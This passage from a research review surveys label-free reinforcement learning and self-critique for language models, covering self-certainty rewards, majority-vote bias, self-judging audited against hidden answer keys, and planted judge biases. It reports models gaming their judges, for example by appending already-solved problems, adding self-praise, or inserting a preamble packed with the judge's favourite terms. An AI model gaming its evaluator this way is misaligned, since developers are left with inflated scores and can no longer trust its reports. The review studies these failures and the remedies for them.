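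The self-certainty model's gains on maths came very early, however. After ten training steps, it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly more than at the end of training. The model trained with the answer key kept improving, from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH500.

#### How confidence training fails

Zhao and colleagues found that the model's performance collapsed when they used entropy or random values as the reward. A model can probably keep its entropy low by writing repetitive text, in which each token is easy to predict. Performance also collapsed when they adjusted the model directly to raise its self-certainty, instead of using self-certainty to choose between its answers.

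In another run, an unchanged copy of the original model measured the confidence of the model in training. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to end its answers with an extra problem it had already solved. This raised its reward, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the current model measured its own confidence, because the measure changed along with the model.

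A model has time to find the weaknesses of a judge that stays fixed during training. Simonds and colleagues used a fixed judge, and the model exploited it with three of their four prompts. This complicates the theoretical argument that a judge becomes more dangerous when it changes with the model, since it can then reinforce its own errors.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares four certainty-based rewards against answer-key training on programming tasks. It tracks answer length, entropy and repetition to find the causes of collapse. Developers can monitor all three without an answer key, but a model can also become confidently wrong without repeating itself.

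### Why the Qwen results needed checking

Many of these successes involve Qwen 2.5 models. Zuo and colleagues added models from other developers to their experiments, citing Shao and colleagues (2025) on the importance of testing several models. MATH-500 scores rose by 20 to 40 points for Qwen 2.5 models, 14 to 18 for Llama models and 5 to 10 for Mistral models.

The untrained Qwen models could do more maths than their scores reflected. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right but 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to write shorter responses and state an answer.

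Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smaller model in Zhao and colleagues' study, is an even clearer case. It first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training with self-certainty as the reward, it scored 71.1%. The model can't have learned that much school maths from its own confidence, so it must have known most of it already. Almost any reward that favours coherent answers could produce a large gain in such a model, so the model is a poor test of whether confidence identifies correct answers.

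Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty also worked as a reward for models other than Qwen, including Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The AIME gain of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is also hard to attribute to formatting, because that model had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

### When the most common answer is wrong

The main problem with majority votes is that the model's usual answer can be wrong, and taking more samples does not fix this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the error into this bias and chance error, which arises when a small number of samples doesn't reflect what the model usually answers. They conclude that the bias generally can't be detected without outside information.

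Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Number of answers in the vote | Chance that the vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 15 | 21% |
| 65 | 5% |

Including more answers in the vote reduces random error, but on this question the right answer won only by chance. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how training then makes the popular wrong answer more common in each round.

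Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole spread of answers, because a vote discards everything except the winner, including right answers that came second. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also learns from answers that are probably wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where a different answer could easily have won the vote. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

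These methods help when the model is unsure, but not when it confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to check the answers, which adds information from outside the model. Answer keys remain a strong alternative where they exist. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that training with an answer key gave higher average scores than Self-Harmony and Co-Reward, two earlier methods that don't use one.

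### Verdicts, agreement and evidence compared

Most of these experiments used maths, where people can easily check the result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) instead compared rewards on questions about people, such as whether a speaker is joking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B without correct answers, tested it on new questions and averaged each score over three runs.

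| Reward | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Agreement among answers | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Own verdict | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Comparative evidence | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Who or what decides | Language model | Dataset labels | Dataset labels | Language model |

The model's own verdict, from a copy that did not change during training, helped slightly on three tasks and hurt on humour. Agreement helped on two and hurt on two. Comparative evidence was the researchers' own method. In this method, the unchanged copy takes two competing answers and writes tests that would favour one over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a test might ask whether the speaker's tone matches the words. The copy then checks each test against the recording or text, and each answer gets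 a score:

score = share of its supporting tests that pass − share of its opposing tests that pass

The answer with the highest score earns the reward, regardless of how often the model gave it. The same copy of the model makes all the judgments, so the improvement over its direct verdict comes from asking it narrower questions.

Ong and colleagues also tried the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, training the model on the test questions. On user preferences, the model's score fell from 44.7 to 36.5 when each vote used four answers, and to 18.3 when it used sixteen. Using more answers per vote also lowered scores on intentions and humour, but raised them on sentiment. The declines fit the argument that when a model's most common answer is wrong, a larger vote selects it more reliably.

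The advantage of comparative evidence is well supported for sentiment and humour, where scores were based on the dataset's labels. On intentions, its lead over the model's own verdict was small enough that it could be due to chance. The very large gain on user preferences is less certain because a language model marked the answers. That task may also suit comparative evidence unusually well, since people often state their preferences earlier in the conversation, where they can be detected by a test.

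The new method also depends on updating the tests as the model's answers change. In a single run on user preferences, the model scored 77.8 with updated tests but 46.6 with fixed ones, which was barely more than it scored without training. Even with twelve tests per question, the method identified the right answer on the training questions only 69% of the time for sentiment and 66% for humour.

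## Self-judged training audited with a hidden answer key

A rising reward shows that the judge accepts more answers, but not whether more of them are right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts and checked the same answers against a key the models never saw. The judge came to accept nearly every answer, but accuracy did not improve.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

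The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the GSM8K school maths problems. In each round, the model answered 128 training questions four times each, graded every answer from 0 to 1, and accepted those it graded 0.5 or higher. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question. For the audit, the model answered and judged 1,319 other questions, while a program checked its final numbers against the answer key. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20.

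Accuracy was only 0.20 because Zhou had switched reasoning off and told the model to return just a final answer and a brief trace of its working. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is usually wrong. Zhou considers this the situation most at risk, since models are also often wrong on problems at the limit of their ability. With reasoning allowed, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

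### The judge-truth gap

The judge-truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Then:

share accepted = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

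The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers it rejects. The two kinds of error can cancel out, as they can in the DBG score of Chen, Wang and colleagues.

In Zhou's main experiment, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share that were correct stayed at 0.20, so the gap grew from 0.52 to 0.74. Zhou also reports that the trained model's judge accepted right answers only about 6 points more often than wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones, so about 74 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted.

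The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because f is at most 1 and the second term can only lower the result. At an accuracy of 0.20, the limit is 0.80, which a judge reaches by accepting everything. Zhou tested four sizes of Qwen3 on a smaller set of 128 questions, and all came fairly close to their limits.

| Model | Accuracy after training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.635 |
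| Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.701 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.331 | 0.669 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.531 |

A model that is right 95% of the time can't have a gap above 0.05, even if its judge accepts every answer. But such a judge gives right and wrong answers the same reward, so the model can't learn from that reward despite the small gap.

As a control, Zhou ran the same training but used the answer key to decide which answers to reward. Accuracy barely changed there either, so the judge doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The control also shows that the rise in acceptance came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from DPO itself.

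### Errors that also fool other judges

The training appears to have exploited more than Qwen's preference for its own text, because judges from other developers also accepted a larger share of wrong answers afterward. When Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B judge the same answers, Llama accepted 57% of the wrong ones after training, up from 48%, and Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted 77%.

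Gemma, which wrote none of the answers, accepted wrong ones about as often as the model that wrote them. The training seems to have led the model to mistakes that look plausible to language models in general, and it also created many of these mistakes. After training, all three judges (Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma) newly accepted the wrong answers to 255 questions. For 117 of those, none of the three had accepted the model's earlier answer.

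#### A committee as the reward

A mixed committee gave little protection here, although it can reduce one judge's bias in ordinary grading. Zhou counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. In one run, this committee accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. It would have accepted 47% if the judges had made their mistakes independently.

The result was worse when the committee supplied the training reward. The committee accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the committee, accepted 56% before and 85% after. Training on the votes favours answers that every member accepts, whereas in ordinary grading the answers don't change in response to the votes.

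#### The same experiment with Gemma

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. Those runs also produced much longer answers. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly, so a developer who had trained the model only once might have seen no problem.

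### Separate judges, worked solutions

All of these results come from a single author, but an independent experiment found much the same. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The models wrote out full solutions, and a separate model, which stayed fixed during training, judged them. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge. Acceptance rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on 200 new problems, averaged over runs, did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12.

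The table shows five of the combinations, before training and after 150 steps.

| Model in training | Judge | Share accepted | Share right | Judge-truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.62, 1.00 | 0.33, 0.02 | 0.29, 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57, 0.91 | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60, 0.88 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.27, 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.47, 0.58 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.25 |
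| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.05, 0.17 |

With the weakest judge, the judge ended up accepting nearly all of the model's answers, almost none of which were correct. Better judges limited the damage, but none clearly improved the model. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so relying on the judges' verdicts did prevent some progress for that model. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points with the key, which could be chance.

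The errors look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 3 more than Randy, and Quincy 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted this answer.

Wang measured how much each judge's false-positive rate rose, as a share of the maximum possible rise. Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the figure was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Qwen was the hardest to fool even though it came from the trained model's own family, so a preference for related text can't explain which judges did worst. Qwen was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, which probably mattered more than its family.

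The shared weakness has limits, however. Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, and those that had fooled the two larger ones only partly fooled it, so some of the errors must depend on weaknesses specific to one judge.

#### Models still go easier on their own mistakes

Self-preference can be present even when other judges are fooled too. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own and one another's wrong answers with authorship hidden. Even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that would accept another model's error half the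 time would accept its own about 70% to 90% of the time.

So a self-judge may start out too lenient towards its own mistakes, but training on its verdicts adds errors that other models also accept. Replacing it with an unrelated judge would remove that initial leniency but would not prevent most of the errors that training adds.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy keeps the same model as judge but changes how it judges. Telling Qwen3-4B to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure did not help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the other answer only if the two matched. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the answer being judged was in the prompt throughout.

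That test used 128 questions with roughly 90 wrong answers, so 0.012 is about one mistake. A larger test on all 1,319 questions supports the result. Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the answer it was judging, and again accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

A wrong answer can pass this check only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it is judging, this gives another limit:

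false-positive rate ≤ share of those questions that the judge gets wrong

Qwen3-4B got 7% of the problems wrong. The 71.9% is about ten times that, so the judge that was only told to recompute can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that the answer in the prompt influenced its judgments.

Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge generate more tokens. In the runs with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the Qwen3-4B judge that solved the problem before judging could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

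Used as a training reward, the method also stopped the model from learning to fool the judge. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, a judge that solved each problem first accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same questions. The model's accuracy at maths stayed about level in both cases.

#### When the judge can't solve the problem

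Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can do the task. In another experiment, which involved no training, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. When Qwen3-8B first committed to its own solution, its judge-truth gap for the chosen programs fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

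Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same division with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in batches of eight, and a search kept the two best from each batch as the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests available to the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Each setting had two runs of 96 programs.

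| Task | Wrong programs with high scores, ordinary judge | Wrong programs with high scores, judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations such as "2h 30m" | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave that as a reason for a perfect score. The remedy fixed this because the judge committed to a correct solution. On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and in one run the programs' hidden-test score settled at 0.667, exactly the same as that solution's.

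The success on intervals may have been partly luck, since Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three attempts when Gozel tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. A quick test of whether a judge can do the task is therefore more informative than the judge's size. Gozel's study covers four small tasks, two of which showed no errors to correct. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated graders.

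Having the judge solve the problem again also gives little protection when it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. In the medical experiment by Jin and colleagues, models that answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Solving again is more useful in school maths, because a model that made a slip while answering quickly can often get the sum right with more working, whereas a model that misreads a scan is likely to misread it again.

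The other condition is that a program or the judge must be able to tell whether two answers match. This is easy with a number but not with an essay or medical advice. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests instead, but has not tried this for open-ended writing.

#### Other ways to keep the reward honest

Where an answer key exists for part of the data, using it occasionally may be enough to keep self-judged training from collapsing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its work, such as whether the solution is correct. When a model evaluated itself in a very long training run, its accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the questions, or even 1%, prevented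 the collapse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, reports that having two models argue against each other before a judge can also reduce the problem.

### What carries over to new questions

Zhou's and Wang's models learned to fool judges on problems they had not trained on. The harm can differ with short factual questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer such questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept.

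Rewarding a wrong answer mostly affected only the question it answered. On training questions, a judge accepted the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The form of an answer did carry over. When the grader rewarded length, the models also wrote longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. This may be why judges are more likely to reward wrong answers in maths. A model can learn a convincing way of writing that works on any maths problem, but a wrong capital city can only be rewarded on one question.

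A judge's wrong rejections affect the model's answers to other questions much more than its wrong approvals do. The training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the other former states' capitals it had known, although it got 94% of the refused ones right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The judge-truth gap would not reveal this, because refusing questions the model can answer lowers both the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy.

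Using a majority vote of five judges as the reward also failed here. The two models stopped answering correctly on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had initially gotten right, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

Training without any judge worked nearly as well as training with the real answer key. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if it appeared at least 20 times. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Over six combinations of model and question set, this method scored an average of 0.2 points out of 100 lower than the answer key. In one combination, where the model was often confidently wrong, it scored 3.4 points lower. Setting the right threshold also requires some questions with known answers. The vote took place before training and never changed, so the model could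 not influence it during training.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known ones. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against a rubric, and a second copy checked for a particular feature. The reward for Qwen3-4B, the model in training, was:

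reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a rigid format, friendly closing wishes, and self-praise, such as a final remark that the answer meets every requirement. Any model could write such praise about any answer, so rewarding it doesn't require the judge to recognise or prefer its own text.

The researchers tried each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical questions. In six of the eight cases, the model began to exploit the bonus while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which this began and the trained model's score on a separate instruction-following benchmark or on HealthBench.

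| Planted preference | Instructions: step | Instructions: score | Medical: step | Medical: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Rigid format | 301 | 27.3 | not exploited | – |
| Friendly closing wishes | not exploited | – | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on HealthBench. Self-praise was the slowest bias to develop, but it did the most damage, leaving the model well below its starting scores on both benchmarks.

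The delay may have occurred because learning to do the task well discouraged self-praise at first. Early in training, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were about half as high for good answers as for poor ones. Once the model had learned to earn the bonus, self-praise spread quickly. A developer who checked the run at step 400 would have seen no sign of trouble.

A benchmark judged by another language model could also have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge happens to reward the same habits.

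The planted bonus was large and perfectly consistent, and the study trained only one small model, so we can't infer much about other training runs from the step numbers. But developers also treat self-praise as a practical problem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that simulate the environments in which AI agents work, warns that a model can raise its score by inserting praise for itself into its predictions. The developers base part of the reward on a rule-based correctness check, which such praise can't influence.

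## Self-critique and revision without retraining

A model can also act on its own judgments without any training. It writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, while its weights stay fixed and only the text in its prompt changes. The model may miss errors in its draft or report errors that are not there. Its revisions may also drift towards whatever it scores highly, so that the score rises without the answer improving.

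### Self-Refine

In Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, the model's feedback on its own draft has to point to a passage and suggest a change. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the feedback was that the loop was slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The process ends after a set number of rounds, or when the model finds nothing more to fix.

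The method looked very successful in a 2023 paper, which reported an average gain of about 20 points over seven tasks. Some of these gains look larger than they are. GPT-4's revised chat replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts, and the paper subtracts the drafts' 25.4% to report a gain of 49 points. The revisions were about 25 points above an even split.

Self-critique and revision raised GPT-4's accuracy on school maths only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of its maths answers. When an outside source identified wrong answers, the gain rose to 5 points or more, so the model could fix some errors that it had failed to find.

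### Revising answers that may be right

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that accuracy fell when models reviewed and revised their answers without any hint about whether the first answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
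| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to criticise its answer can itself lead the model to change it, especially on common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant.

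Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar loops, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. This gain is weak evidence that the model can criticise itself. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the untried options would correct half its mistakes in two rounds and raise its score to about 88%.

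One of Self-Refine's gains also disappeared under a fairer comparison. The task was to write a text using up to 30 given words, and the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% with one call. Self-Refine's revisions then lowered the score to 75.1% and took seven calls.

### Translations that improve only in the model's view

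In those experiments the critic gave a poor diagnosis. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, also tracked the critic's scores from round to round. They defined a model's self-bias as:

self-bias = average of (model's score for its own answer − outside score for the same answer)

Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model scored its own translations on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 was perfect, subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. The outside score came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation, and the researchers rescaled BLEURT's scores to the same range.

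Self-bias grew over ten rounds of revision. As a check, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models before and after the revisions. The translations had not measurably improved, but by the student's marks, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

One Yoruba sentence was about 4-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the translation used the word "non-diabetic" but kept the error that the rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, while the human marker again gave it −11.

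The same growth appeared on maths problems, where the outside scores came from an answer key, and on the word-inclusion task, where they came from a program that searched for the words. The later translations did score higher on an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding. A critic that scores fluent text as accurate would reward this kind of change.

A model that overrated everyone's translations would also show self-bias, so self-bias is not quite the same as self-preference. A smaller test came closer to measuring self-preference, using 100 translations by another system that GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated. After each model paraphrased the translations in its own style, its scores rose relative to BLEURT's, mainly because the paraphrases were worse than the originals but the model rated them higher.

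The rule for accepting revisions probably causes some of the growth too. If a model's scores contain random errors, keeping only the higher-scoring versions tends to keep those it has overrated, even if the writer never adapts to the critic. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when models chose the best of several translations by their own scores, with no criticism or rewriting. Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate translation to 20.9 points with 32.

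Outside feedback helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues used a model that compares each translation with a reference translation and reports the location, type and severity of each error, without supplying the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice, and its score from human raters rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Translations by GPT-3.5 and Gemini also improved. But this feedback requires a correct translation, which someone who needs a translation does not have. Model size alone helped a little. Llama 2 70B's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

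### Essays and the shared conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, checked a model's scores for its own edits against scores from human readers. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was both author and judge, and edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, the judge gave advice and scored the essay from 1 to 10. Twenty-three people, most with a background in the humanities, scored the essays against the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions from the same series of edits.

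GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human scores, but it scored the edited essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and advice, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A simple liking for its own prose should have inflated those scores too.

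The conversation must therefore have contributed. The researchers let each role see either one or three previous rounds, in all four combinations. The judge's scores differed clearly from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap between judge and human scores was not statistically significant. Perhaps a judge raises its score when it sees that the author has followed its advice, but then it should also do so when it sees three rounds and the author sees one. Each combination had only 23 essays, so the study could have missed smaller gaps. Scoring the final version in a fresh session is a simple precaution in any case.

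### A prompt full of the judge's favourite words

Drift can last beyond one conversation if the loop rewrites a prompt that a developer then keeps. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case from contract review. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that looks for faulty clauses, and a judge from the same model family compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge heavily weighted certain terms, and the rewritten prompt made the agent begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of them.

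The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses. No weights changed, but the new prompt led to the same habit in every later answer, much as training on the judge's verdicts would have done. The percentages are rough because test sets of this type had fewer than 20 cases each and the pass rates come from single runs. The judge's favourite terms also may not have been typical of its own writing, since any consistent preference would have had the same effect.

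### Do newer models correct themselves?

Many newer models check their work while they answer, which may leave fewer errors for a second pass to find. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of answers by small DeepSeek-R1 models, but in 1% to 2% of answers by the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

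*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in subjects such as law, maths and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist averaging ten criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models then revised their answers up to four times, with different amounts of help.

| Model | First answer | Revised without help | Revised with the full checklist | Revised after hearing which criteria it had failed |
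|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not reported | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | not reported | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a problem but struggle to identify it. The very small gains without help support this, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points on law. The large gains with the checklist are harder to interpret. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the solution. The models also received the checklist only after the first draft, and Huang and colleagues found that clear instructions at the start could work better than revision.

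Self-correction works much better when the model can check its answer against explicit rules. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used satisfiability problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as shares of all questions.

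| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability problems | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

DeepSeek V3.1 made a similar gain on the satisfiability problems, from 78.6% to 92.7%. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 12% of its wrong answers but abandoned 77% of its right ones. Its score rose slightly only because it had so few right answers to lose. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

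### Bringing in another model

If a critic model misses errors, a developer can have it commit to its own answer before reviewing, as Zhou did, or use a different model as the critic. Lu and colleagues compared the second option with self-checking on nine sets of problems, having 21 models judge their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from other families. They measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set of solutions.

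On average, models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Models also accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions resembled their own. Similarly, *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that most models were worse at judging their own reasoning about sound recordings than other models' reasoning, although two were better at judging their own.

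Some of this difference would appear without any favouritism. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking its own answers, but it can gain far more by checking a weaker model's answers. Its own remaining mistakes are also likely to be subtle. Lu and colleagues did not match the wrong solutions for difficulty, as Roytburg and colleagues tried to do with their control, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the relationship between the models.

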